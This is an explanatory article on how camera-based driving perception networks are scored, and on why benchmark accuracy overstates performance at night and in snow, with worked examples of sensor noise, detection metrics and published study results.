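# Driving perception at night and in snow, and why benchmark accuracy misleads

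## How a driving perception network works and how it is scored

A perception system is the part of a car that turns measurements from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road, vehicles and people around it. Self-driving cars depend on such a system, and so does automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the car detects an imminent collision. Perception systems rely heavily on cameras. *FisheyeDetNet* (2024), a paper on object detection with wide-angle cameras, gives a range of 4 to 20 cameras for a modern automated vehicle. Many vehicles add radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and some add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

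Driving perception systems interpret street images with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers fitted to example data rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers grade these networks on public collections of labelled images, most of which show clear days. The networks are less accurate in darkness and snow.

### From the sensor to the brakes

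A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells. In an ordinary colour camera, each cell sits behind a filter and measures only one colour. An image signal processor, usually a dedicated circuit, turns these measurements into a picture. It fills in the missing colours at each cell (demosaicing), reduces noise, corrects white balance and colour, and compresses the range of brightness (tone mapping). Tone mapping discards a lot of brightness information. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded images with 16 bits per value, which allows 65,536 levels of brightness, and also released 8-bit versions, which allow 256. They adjusted the tone mapping for each image separately because annotators found the results easier to label, but they acknowledge that this made the images less realistic.

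Camera engineers generally tune the processor for human eyes. In *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023) note that this tuning is mostly subjective, so the picture depends on who did it, even though the picture may now feed a safety-critical detector. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) presents a method that picks processing steps to suit object detection. In its experiments, colour correction, sharpening or blurring, and tone mapping all affected detection accuracy, but noise reduction was not crucial, contrary to earlier work.

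The finished picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The last layers convert these patterns into the output, whose form depends on the task. In semantic segmentation, the network scores every class (road, sidewalk, person and so on) at each pixel and assigns the pixel the highest-scoring class. In object detection, it outputs a list of labelled boxes, each with a confidence score.

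Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built a fairly simple detector of this kind for *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. Its three small output layers estimate each pedestrian's centre, height in pixels, and a fine correction to the centre. The raw output contains many overlapping boxes around the same person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes its close neighbours. A confidence threshold then removes the boxes that score below it. Engineers have to choose this threshold, and a lower one detects more people but produces more false alarms.

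Tracking software then links the boxes from successive frames into objects, each with a path and a speed. It combines these with data from the other sensors and passes them to the software that plans the car's movement and commands the brakes. A single encounter between the car and a pedestrian spans many frames, so missing the pedestrian in one frame may not matter.

A long run of misses does matter, because the car may get too close to stop. Feifel and colleagues calculated how far away a car travelling at 30 km/h must detect a pedestrian to stop in time. On a slippery road (friction coefficient 0.3), braking takes 12 metres and the car covers another 4 during 0.4 seconds of processing, both rounded up. A safety margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car add 6 more, for a total of 22. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in a Cityscapes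 image. At 60 km/h the same formula gives 61 metres, and the person is roughly 70 pixels high.

### What training does

The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random or come from a network already trained on general photographs. The training program runs labelled images through the network, measures the gap between the output and the labels, and shifts every weight slightly to narrow the gap. Feifel and colleagues trained for up to 50,000 such steps of eight images each.

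People make the labels by hand, and researchers also use them as the ground truth for scoring the output. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021) prefer the word "reference" in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, a guide written for medical imaging, because a label only approximates the truth, which is usually unknown. The approximation is good on clear daytime streets. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they gave 96% of the pixels the same class.

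This procedure does not reward correct output on images unlike the training images. The network learns to use whatever patterns separate the classes in the training set, and some of those patterns may hold only there. For example, the dark shadow under a car is a reliable clue on a sunny street but is missing at night. Domain shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is later used on, and even a mild shift can affect accuracy. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on 500 images and found it 3.8 percentage points more accurate on pictures from the end of the recording year than on the test set as a whole. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the cause. Training specifically for cloudy or for sunny weather raised accuracy in that weather but not on the balanced test set. All of these pictures were taken in daytime, without heavy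 rain or snow.

### Scoring boxes

To score a detector, researchers first need a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the labelled box share, divided by the area they cover together. Take two boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 high, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so

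IoU = 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6.

The prediction counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a smaller object. If the pedestrian were twice as far away and the box 20 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel error would give an IoU of 0.33, and the detection would fail at both thresholds.

A predicted box that matches a labelled object is a true positive. One that matches nothing, or that duplicates an earlier match, is a false positive, and a labelled object without a match is a miss, or false negative. From these counts follow four simple measures:

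- Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct.
- Recall is the share of real objects found.
- The miss rate is the share not found, or 1 minus recall.
- False positives per image is the number of false alarms divided by the number of images.

All four change with the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) combines the results over all thresholds by ranking the detections from most to least confident and computing precision and recall after each one. Suppose the images contain three pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes that, in this ranking, are right, wrong, right and wrong.

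| Rank | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Each pedestrian contributes the precision at the rank where the detector found them, and the third, whom it never found, contributes zero:

AP = (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.56.

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate it. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the older procedure from the PASCAL VOC image collection, which averages the precision at eleven fixed levels of recall and here gives 6/11, or about 0.55. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP. Some benchmarks, following the COCO collection of everyday photographs, also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives much lower numbers than a single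 threshold of 0.5. An AP of 30 on one dataset may therefore reflect better detection than an AP of 50 on another.

Two properties of AP matter for a car. First, low-ranked false alarms may not lower it. The fourth detection in the example is a false alarm, but it does not change AP, and neither would a hundred more ranked below it. Second, AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If every score fell by half in the dark, AP on night images would not change, but a car with a fixed threshold could miss many more people. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) makes the related criticism that AP does not show which threshold to use in operation.

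Researchers who work on pedestrian detection often report the log-average miss rate instead. This is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. Lower is better. Feifel and colleagues list ten methods, published between 2018 and 2022, that score between 8.7% and 11.0% on pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

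These scores are for single frames, so even a low rate of false alarms adds up quickly on video. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) takes 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working point for a real system. At the 17 frames per second of the Cityscapes camera, that would average 1.7 false pedestrians every second. No car could brake for each of them, so the tracking stage has to filter them out, and a tracker that waits for confirmation over several frames uses up some of the 22 metres.

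### Scoring pixels

For segmentation, IoU compares sets of pixels. For each class, researchers count the pixels correctly assigned to it (TP), wrongly assigned to it (FP) and wrongly assigned to another class (FN), and compute TP / (TP + FP + FN). The mean over classes is mIoU. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that one network trained on American street scenes scored 94.3% on road, 90.2% on car, 62.4% on person, 22.1% on rider and zero on train. Its mIoU over all 19 classes was 56.9%.

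Cityscapes pools the pixel counts over the entire test set before dividing, so a pedestrian 200 pixels tall, who covers about a hundred times the area of one 20 pixels tall, also counts about a hundred times as much. To correct this bias toward large objects, Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that gives small ones more weight, but mIoU remained the usual measure. Pixels that the annotators marked as unclear are excluded.

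### The datasets and their leaderboards

Researchers divide a dataset into training, validation and test images. They fit the network's weights on the training images, compare versions of the network on the validation images, and use the test images for the final score, because a network can do well on images it was trained on without doing well on new ones. Organisers commonly withhold the test labels and compute the scores themselves to stop researchers from tuning their networks to the test. Not all researchers keep these steps separate. Feifel and colleagues picked the best version of each detector by its miss rate on a validation set and then reported results on the same set, which tends to make detectors look slightly better than they are.

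Cityscapes is one of three datasets that recur in research on driving. A team from Daimler and German research institutes recorded it by driving a car with a stereo camera behind the windshield through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, in spring, summer and autumn. Annotators labelled 5,000 images pixel by pixel, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and another 20,000 coarsely. They used 30 classes, of which 19 count in the benchmark. The team split the detailed images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with no city in more than one part. They avoided heavy rain and snow, arguing that such weather needs specialised methods and datasets.

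BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley, and collaborators, consists of 100,000 dashcam videos of 40 seconds each. Tens of thousands of drivers recorded them, mainly around New York and San Francisco, at all hours and in varied weather, including snow. Annotators drew boxes around objects of ten categories in one frame of each video and labelled 10,000 images pixel by pixel. The dataset has enough night images for Yu and colleagues to measure domain shift directly. A detector trained on 30,000 daytime images reached an AP of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on the rest. When the same detector was trained on 30,000 non-daytime images instead, it reached only 25.3 on non-daytime images and 25.9 on daytime ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap in the first result to a discrepancy between domains, but much of it seems to come from night images being harder, whatever the training.

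The company nuTonomy recorded nuScenes in Boston and Singapore with two small electric cars, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and released the full dataset in March 2019. The team picked 1,000 interesting 20-second scenes by hand, including some at night and in rain (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). Annotators drew 3D boxes around objects of 23 classes at half-second intervals in the recordings. A slightly misplaced box around something as thin as a pedestrian may not overlap the true one at all, so nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Its main score, the nuScenes detection score, gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing.

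A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods on one dataset by a headline figure, the single score people usually report for a model. The headline figure is mIoU for Cityscapes and the detection score for nuScenes. Differences between the top methods can be very small. In a comparison in *OmniScene* (2025), the best two methods on the nuScenes validation images have the same mAP, 0.418, and detection scores of 0.526 and 0.525.

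The ranking of detectors also depends on the metric. In the 2019 results of Caesar and colleagues, the camera-only detector MonoDIS and the lidar detector PointPillars had almost the same mAP, 30.4% and 30.5%, but PointPillars had the higher detection score, 45.3% to 38.4%. When the team added tracking and measured the longest time for which each system lost an object, MonoDIS had shorter gaps than any other system, including the lidar method that won the challenge. For a car about to brake, the length of that gap may matter more than the headline figure, which doesn't include it.

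A test score estimates accuracy on new images from the same pool, with similar streets, cameras, hours and weather. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, a dataset of Swiss street scenes in fog, darkness, rain and snow, define normal conditions as daytime and clear weather, with no precipitation and no snow on the ground, and all other conditions as adverse. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and ran them without adjustment on ACDC. Testing day-trained models this way lets researchers measure the domain shift in the laboratory. People choosing, regulating or riding in a car need to know what they can conclude about a snowy night from a score on a mostly clear, mostly daytime test set.

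## What darkness does to the camera image and to detection

Light reaches a camera sensor as photons, and each cell of the sensor turns some of the photons that hit it into electrons. When the exposure ends, a circuit measures the collected charge. Photons arrive at random, so two neighbouring cells aimed at the same grey coat collect slightly different numbers of them. Engineers call this variation shot noise. For an average of N electrons it is about √N, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 electrons and 32% at 10. The measuring circuit adds an error of its own, read noise, which is the same in bright and dim light. If r is the read noise in electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

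SNR = N / √(N + r²).

In daylight, N is often in the thousands, so r makes almost no difference. At night, N can be so small that both kinds of noise matter.

### A pedestrian in the headlights

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing stands 25 metres ahead on an unlit road, and each pixel showing the coat collects 90 electrons. (All numbers here are illustrative.) Headlight illumination falls with the square of distance, so at 75 metres each pixel collects 90 / 9 = 10 electrons. The read noise is 3 electrons. The camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 1,000 × 1.7 / d pixels tall at a distance of d metres.

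| Distance | Electrons per pixel | SNR | Height in pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m | 90 | 9.0 | 68 |
| 50 m | 22.5 | 4.0 | 34 |
| 75 m | 10 | 2.3 | 23 |

At 75 metres the pedestrian covers a ninth as many pixels as at 25, and each pixel collects a ninth as much light, so the camera receives 1/81 as much light from this person. A sensor with no read noise would only raise the last signal-to-noise ratio from 2.3 to 3.2. The remaining noise is in the light itself, and the only way to reduce it relative to the signal is to collect more photons.

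At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a car travels 14 metres during a half-second delay. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 27.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres, for a total of about 69 metres. If the pedestrian is 75 metres away, the system has 6 metres, or roughly a fifth of a second, to detect someone 23 pixels tall. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car would need about 145 metres to stop. At that distance the pedestrian's coat yields fewer than 3 electrons per pixel, with an SNR below 1.

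On real roads, street lamps help a great deal. But low beams point downward to avoid dazzling other drivers, so the upper body of a distant pedestrian gets even less light than the square law predicts.

### Exposure, glare and 8 bits

The camera can collect more photons by exposing for longer. Four times the exposure gives 40 electrons at 75 metres and raises the SNR from 2.3 to 5.7, but it also increases motion blur. When a car turns at 10 degrees per second, the scene moves across this camera's image at about 175 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/120 second blurs the image by 1.5 pixels, and one of 1/30 second blurs it by 6, nearly the full width of a person at 75 metres.

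Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this conflict by driving slowly when they recorded *DarkDriving*, a dataset of matching day and night images. They planned their routes at about 9 miles per hour to prevent blur and recorded 6 images per second at night instead of 10 so that each exposure could last longer. These images are probably cleaner than those from a car at normal speed.

Amplification brightens a dark image, but it multiplies the signal and the noise already present by the same factor. It raises the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) only by making errors that enter after the amplifier smaller relative to the signal.

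An oncoming headlight fills every cell it falls on, because a cell can hold only so many electrons, say 10,000. A longer exposure fills more cells. The lens and windshield also scatter some of the light over the rest of the image, as they do with low sun by day. If this glare adds 100 electrons to each pixel of the distant coat, software can subtract the average glare but not its shot noise, so the SNR falls from 2.3 to 10 / √(10 + 100 + 9) ≈ 0.9.

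The image signal processor then has to fit everything from the coat to the headlights into 256 brightness levels. If it divided the range of 10,000 electrons equally, each level would span 39 electrons and the coat, at 10 electrons, would come out pure black. A typical tone curve (a power of 1/2.2) assigns more levels to dark areas, which puts the coat on level 11 and a background of 5 electrons on level 8. Noise reduction or video compression may well erase this three-level difference between the pedestrian and the road.

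### What the network loses

Darkness obscures edges first. Between a coat pixel with 10 electrons and a background pixel with 5, the average difference is 5 electrons, but the noise in that difference is √(10 + 5 + 2 × 9) ≈ 5.7, so a single pair of pixels doesn't reveal the boundary. The network's weighted sums can average over neighbouring pixels, and averaging 100 pixels on each side raises the ratio of difference to noise from 0.9 to 8.7. The network may thus still respond to a faint upright blob at 75 metres when the outlines of arms and legs, which are only a pixel or two wide, are lost in the noise.

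Texture disappears for the same reason. Colour is lost even more easily, because each colour filter admits only part of the light. Context is lost too, because a sidewalk or crossing that makes a pedestrian more likely in daylight may be black at night. In *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also describe blurred outlines, lost detail and low contrast with the background, and add that artificial lamps light the scene unevenly.

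More light does not always help. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026), a collection of night dashcam clips, shows one scene in New York where bright billboards overexpose the image and hide the pedestrians, and another where billboards usefully light the street.

With a fixed confidence threshold, weak evidence usually leads to more misses rather than more false alarms. This fits a manual check of 300 frames in *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, in which recall fell at night while precision stayed high.

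Darkness has a different effect on objects that emit light, such as cars with their lamps on, or reflect it strongly, such as traffic signs. A sign's retroreflective coating sends light back toward its source, whereas cloth scatters the little it reflects in all directions. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested a Qualcomm system that combines a camera with lidar on 221,068 recorded sequences. It missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night. They suggest that headlights make signs stand out against the dark background, and that slower driving at night gives the tracker more frames of each sign. Lidar must also have contributed because it supplies its own light, so a camera alone might not do as well.

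A detector's average score across all kinds of objects can therefore stay fairly high in the dark even when the detector misses most pedestrians. Mahin and colleagues show a night image in which their detector found a nearby vehicle but missed several pedestrians and buses around it.

### How many more people detectors miss at night

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed comparison of day and night in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They ran eight existing pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, and labelled the people in them as adults or children. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The table gives the percentage of these people that each detector missed.

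| Detector | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOX | 10.8 | 17.8 | 40.8 | 54.9 |
| RetinaNet | 12.7 | 19.0 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5 | 7.3 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5 | 6.8 | 25.6 | 33.8 |
| ALFNet | 26.5 | 65.1 | 49.4 | 83.1 |
| CSP | 28.6 | 63.4 | 46.9 | 76.1 |
| MGAN | 27.9 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 69.0 |
| PRNet | 34.8 | 72.6 | 56.9 | 93.0 |
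| Average | 18.8 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 63.2 |

On average, the miss rate for adults doubled at night. Most of the increase came from the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians, whose average rose from 29% to 63%. The average for the four general-purpose detectors rose from 8% to 13%. The pedestrian detectors had probably learned from a narrower set of daytime street images. Li and colleagues did not count false alarms, so their results favour detectors that return many boxes.

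The gap in miss rates between children and adults widened from 22.5 percentage points by day to 25.5 at night. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults both by day and at night, so that finding is well supported. The widening is much less certain, because it appears in only five of the eight detectors and the percentages imply that the night images contain just 71 children. With so few, a miss rate of 63% is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. Size probably explains much of the gap, since children fill smaller boxes and the people the detectors miss also have smaller boxes.

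At night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, whereas by day the rates were practically equal. The contrast of the whole image hardly predicted how many adults they missed, with 23.5% missed at the highest of three contrast levels and 26.0% at the lowest. That makes sense if detection depends on the contrast between the pedestrian and the immediate background, since a black street with bright lamps has plenty of contrast overall even where a pedestrian barely stands out.

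The 50-pixel minimum leaves out many cases that matter for braking. In the worked example, a person 50 pixels tall is 34 metres away, half the distance the car needs to stop from 100 km/h. A camera with a longer focal length would extend this 34-metre limit.

All eight detectors are now old. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on the night images of EuroCity Persons, including YOLO26x, a current general-purpose detector. It used the log-average miss rate, which does take false alarms into account, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. After training only on daytime streets, YOLO26x had a miss rate of 19% and a pedestrian detector from the Pedestron collection had one of 20%. Further training on 4,000 real night images lowered these to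 16% and 14%. Newer detectors can therefore find many pedestrians in the dark, and lack of night training explains some of their errors, though most remained after that training.

Detectors trained from the start on night images show a similar limit. NightOwls is a dataset of 279,000 frames filmed at night or at dawn in seven cities in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. On its standard subset of reasonably large and visible pedestrians, Yao and colleagues report a log-average miss rate of 20.0% for a detector from 2015 and 13.6% for their own network. Their network's miss rate was 22.7% on the small pedestrians in this subset and 46.9% on the partly hidden ones.

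*Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions* (Ghari, Tourani and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 datasets for finding pedestrians at night. All but NightOwls, which has only colour images, include some form of infrared. Nearly half of the 118 works reviewed used one dataset, KAIST, which has about 95,000 pairs of colour and thermal images from South Korea. The field's results therefore depend heavily on one country's streets and on sensors that most cars lack.

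To brake in time, a car must also anticipate whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and data for that task are even scarcer. According to Takken and You, the widely used PIE dataset has no night clips, and the JAAD dataset has 3 out of 347. Their NightSteps dataset has 244 labelled pedestrians from six cities. They showed 115 two-second clips to five people and two general AI models and asked whether the pedestrian in each would cross. The people were right 88% of the time, ChatGPT 79% and Gemini 60%. Since only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed, always answering "no" would have scored 72%. The experiment had no matching daytime clips, so it doesn't measure how much of the difficulty is due to darkness. It also excludes the worst cases, because Takken and You chose footage with clearly visible pedestrians and used a YOLO detector to locate them.

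### Brightening the picture

The easiest remedy is software that brightens the image before it reaches the detector. *AMIEOD* (2026) describes this as the intuitive approach, since a detector trained on well-lit images can be used unchanged. The software can smooth noise and fill in what usually goes with a given dark pattern, but it cannot recover light the sensor never captured, so the added detail may not match the scene. Developers commonly judge the result by how it looks or how closely it resembles a daytime photograph.

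DarkDriving allows a direct comparison between how an image looks and how well a detector finds cars in it. Wang and colleagues had an automated car follow the same routes by day and by night on a closed 69-acre test field in China, past parked cars and controllable street lamps. They kept 9,538 day-night image pairs with camera positions matching to within centimetres, and labelled the cars in them. They then enhanced the night images with six methods and ran a standard detector, YOLOv11, on the enhanced images. Average precision (AP) is calculated here at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

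| Input to the detector | AP |
| --- | --- |
| Night image, unchanged | 0.316 |
| SNR-Aware | 0.363 |
| CLIP-LIT | 0.309 |
| EnlightenGAN | 0.291 |
| LightTheNight | 0.227 |
| Retinexformer | 0.173 |
| LLFormer | 0.161 |

Only one of the six methods improved detection. Retinexformer made the images much more similar to their daytime counterparts, raising a standard similarity score from 6.6 to 23.7 decibels, but it nearly halved the detector's AP. ControlNet, a seventh method that Wang and colleagues left out of the detection test, scored best on most measures that rate an image without comparing it to the real scene. It scored badly on measures that do make that comparison, which they attribute to hallucinated content.

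The best result, an AP of 0.550 with SNR-Aware, is probably too optimistic for an unfamiliar road. Wang and colleagues had further trained the detector on daytime images from the test field, and its AP on unchanged night images was only 0.166. But they had split each recorded sequence at random into training and test images, so SNR-Aware had learned from daylight views of the same parked cars, taken from almost the same positions. The other methods that trained on these pairs had the same advantage and gained far less, so SNR-Aware does seem to be better. The test also contains no labelled pedestrians.

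The gains were smaller on night images from nuScenes, which were taken on public roads. SNR-Aware raised the AP of a camera-only 3D detector from 0.134 to 0.148, and LightTheNight, which was trained with nuScenes images, raised it to 0.176. A different detector that also uses radar reached 0.435 without enhancement and about 0.48 with either method. Adding radar seems to help much more than brightening the image, although the two detectors also differ in other ways.

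Some evaluations cannot show whether enhancement improves detection. *UHD Low-Light Image Enhancement via Real-Time Enhancement Methods with Clifford Information Fusion* (2026) compares methods by how many objects a detector reports and with what confidence. Without ground truth, these counts include false alarms. LLFormer raised the number of reported people from 427 to 507 in that comparison, but it had the lowest AP on DarkDriving.

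A more promising approach is to train the enhancement and the detector together, so that the enhancement is tuned for detection rather than for human viewing. *WTEFNet* (2025), which presents a low-light detector for driver assistance, distinguishes this approach from simply brightening the image and from adapting the detector to the dark without changing the image.

### Unprocessed data and thermal cameras

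A system can also avoid some of the damage by keeping the sensor's original measurements. Twelve bits per value give 4,096 levels, so in a range of 10,000 electrons each step spans only 2.4 electrons. The coat and its background then land on different levels even without a tone curve. High-dynamic-range cameras combine a long exposure for the coat with a short one for the headlights, but an object that moves between the exposures may appear twice or with a smeared edge. Neither method adds photons to a given exposure, so the SNR of 2.3 at 75 metres stays the same. Both help most when bright lights and dark figures appear in the same image.

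*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) compares 22 enhancement networks on ExDark, a set of 7,363 dark photographs, and retrains the detector on the enhanced images. The best detection result came from a simple network whose training images had darkness and noise simulated in the raw sensor data. This is good evidence for modelling the noise realistically, but the detector received processed images, so the experiment does not show what it would gain from raw data.

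Thermal cameras register the far-infrared radiation that warm bodies emit, so they need neither headlights nor daylight. They clearly improve detection in the dark. Yao and colleagues trained and tested their network separately on each type of image in LLVIP, a dataset of aligned colour and infrared images of dark streets. Its log-average miss rate was 19.8% on the colour images and 8.0% on the infrared ones. Three other detectors in their comparison show a similar gap, including an older YOLO version that went from 37.7% to 19.7%. The images come from fixed surveillance cameras, so the size of the gain may differ in a moving car.

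Thermal cameras have drawbacks that have kept them from replacing other cameras. They are expensive, and many of the datasets that Ghari and colleagues list were recorded with thermal cameras of only about 640 by 480 pixels, so a distant pedestrian appears very small unless the field of view is narrow. Windshield glass blocks far-infrared radiation, so the camera has to sit outside the cabin. Contrast drops on hot evenings when the street is about as warm as a person. Painted lane markings and the colour of a traffic light may barely show. Most current approaches therefore combine thermal and colour images.

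A thermal camera can also help if it is used only during development. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) finds and labels pedestrians in the infrared image of each pair, copies the labels to the colour image, and trains a colour-only detector on them. The paper reports accuracy on par with manual labels. The method makes night training data much cheaper, but the car that uses the detector still has only a colour camera, in which a coat that yields 3 electrons per pixel is as faint as before.

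## What snow does to the camera, the scene and the other sensors

The label "snow" on a test image can mean snow in the air, a white road, ice on the lens or a car buried in snow. Each condition degrades different outputs of the perception system, and a single score for snow combines their effects. On ACDC's snow images, Mahin and colleagues measured relative mAP losses of 24% and 16% for two detectors trained on daytime images, and any of the four conditions could have contributed.

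Recordings of real snow are also scarce. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020), or CADC, was the first automated-driving dataset to focus on adverse conditions. Its 7,000 labelled frames are 0.3 seconds apart and come from only 75 short drives, so they show far fewer than 7,000 different scenes. *Boreas* (2022) covers one route driven repeatedly over a year, so it shows the same streets with and without snow. *DSOR* (Kurup and Bos, 2021) introduced WADS, a set of lidar scans from severe winter weather. *LiSnowNet* (2022) counts 1,828 scans in the set. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 km through northern Europe. K-Radar, which Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) use in *RAF*, includes 4D radar, which also measures height.

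| Dataset | Place | Size | Main sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADC | Waterloo, Ontario, on 3 days | 7,000 labelled frames | 8 cameras, lidar |
| Boreas | One repeated route | over 350 km | camera, lidar, radar |
| WADS | Upper Peninsula of Michigan | 1,828 lidar scans, labelled point by point | lidar, cameras |
| Seeing Through Fog | Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland | 13,500 labelled frames, about 4,000 in snow or rain | colour and thermal cameras, lidar, radar |
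| K-Radar | South Korea | 34,994 frames from 58 drives | camera, lidar, 4D radar |

### Falling flakes

The camera from the night example has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If it is mounted in a car travelling at 50 km/h, a snowflake 5 mm across, 2 metres ahead and half a metre to the side, appears 2.5 pixels wide. During a daylight exposure of 1 millisecond, the flake's image moves by less than 2 pixels. During a 10-millisecond exposure at dusk, the car moves 14 cm and the flake becomes a streak 19 pixels long. Detection fails first on objects that are small in the image. A pedestrian 75 metres away is only 23 pixels tall, so one nearby flake can cut the figure in two, while a car 20 metres away is about 90 pixels wide and is barely obscured.

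More distant flakes merge into a veil. Contrast falls with distance d roughly as

C = C₀ · e^(−3d/V),

where V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If V is 300 metres, an object keeps 78% of its contrast at 25 metres and 47% at 75.

At night, headlights make falling snow a bigger problem for the camera. A flake 3 metres from the lamps receives (75/3)² = 625 times as much light per unit area as a pedestrian at 75 metres, and because it is white, it reflects more of that light than a black coat would. High beams light more of the flakes in the camera's view, which is why drivers dip them in heavy snow.

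The measured effect on car detection is surprisingly small. Bijelic and colleagues trained a camera-only detector on clear weather and tested it in places it had not been trained on. Its AP for cars of moderate difficulty was 75.8 in clear weather and 74.4 in snow or rain. But they warn that icy roads have less traffic and more space between vehicles, so fewer cars are hidden behind others. Flakes may therefore have lowered AP by more than the measured 1.4 points. The result is also from 2019, combines snow with rain, and does not cover pedestrians.

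Simulation avoids the problem of changing scenes, because researchers can add flakes to a clear recording and know which pixels the flakes hide. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with Swiss street recordings and uses an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. The simulation doesn't yet account for the car's motion, so the flakes drift down rather than rush toward the lens. *CF-YOLO* (2022) instead uses 2,100 real snow photographs, graded into four levels by how much snow covers the objects.

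### Snow on the road

Lane position is the first output to fail when snow settles. White paint stands out against dark asphalt but has almost no contrast with the snow beside it, and a few centimetres of snow cover it. Drivable area fails next. A network distinguishes road from sidewalk by colour, texture, the line of the kerb and where each usually appears in the image. Snow hides the colour and texture, and 15 cm of it can bury the kerb. Under an overcast sky, there are hardly any shadows to show the remaining differences in height.

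Snow can make people easier to detect by day, because a dark coat has a sharp outline against it. But a camera that sets its exposure by average brightness will darken a white scene, hiding detail within the coat.

In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to measure how snow affects lane detection. They generated 80,000 frames of German rural roads, a quarter in summer and the rest with three depths of snow. They then trained three lane detectors on summer frames and tested them on snow frames. A predicted point on a lane line counted as correct if it was within 5 pixels of the true one.

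| Training | Test | SCNN | RESA | UFLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | Summer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Summer | Light snow, lines visible | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Summer | Road fully covered | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Snow | Road fully covered | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

SCNN and RESA detect almost no lanes on a snow-covered road until they have trained on snow. UFLD keeps most of its accuracy without such training. Gamerdinger and colleagues attribute this to the simulated roads, which all have two lanes of fixed width, a layout UFLD had already learned from the summer data. It probably fills in that layout, so it would get the lanes wrong on a road with a different one. The scores for lane position in metres are harder to interpret. Training on snow raised SCNN's score from 0 to 0.28 on snow-covered roads but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.06 in light snow.

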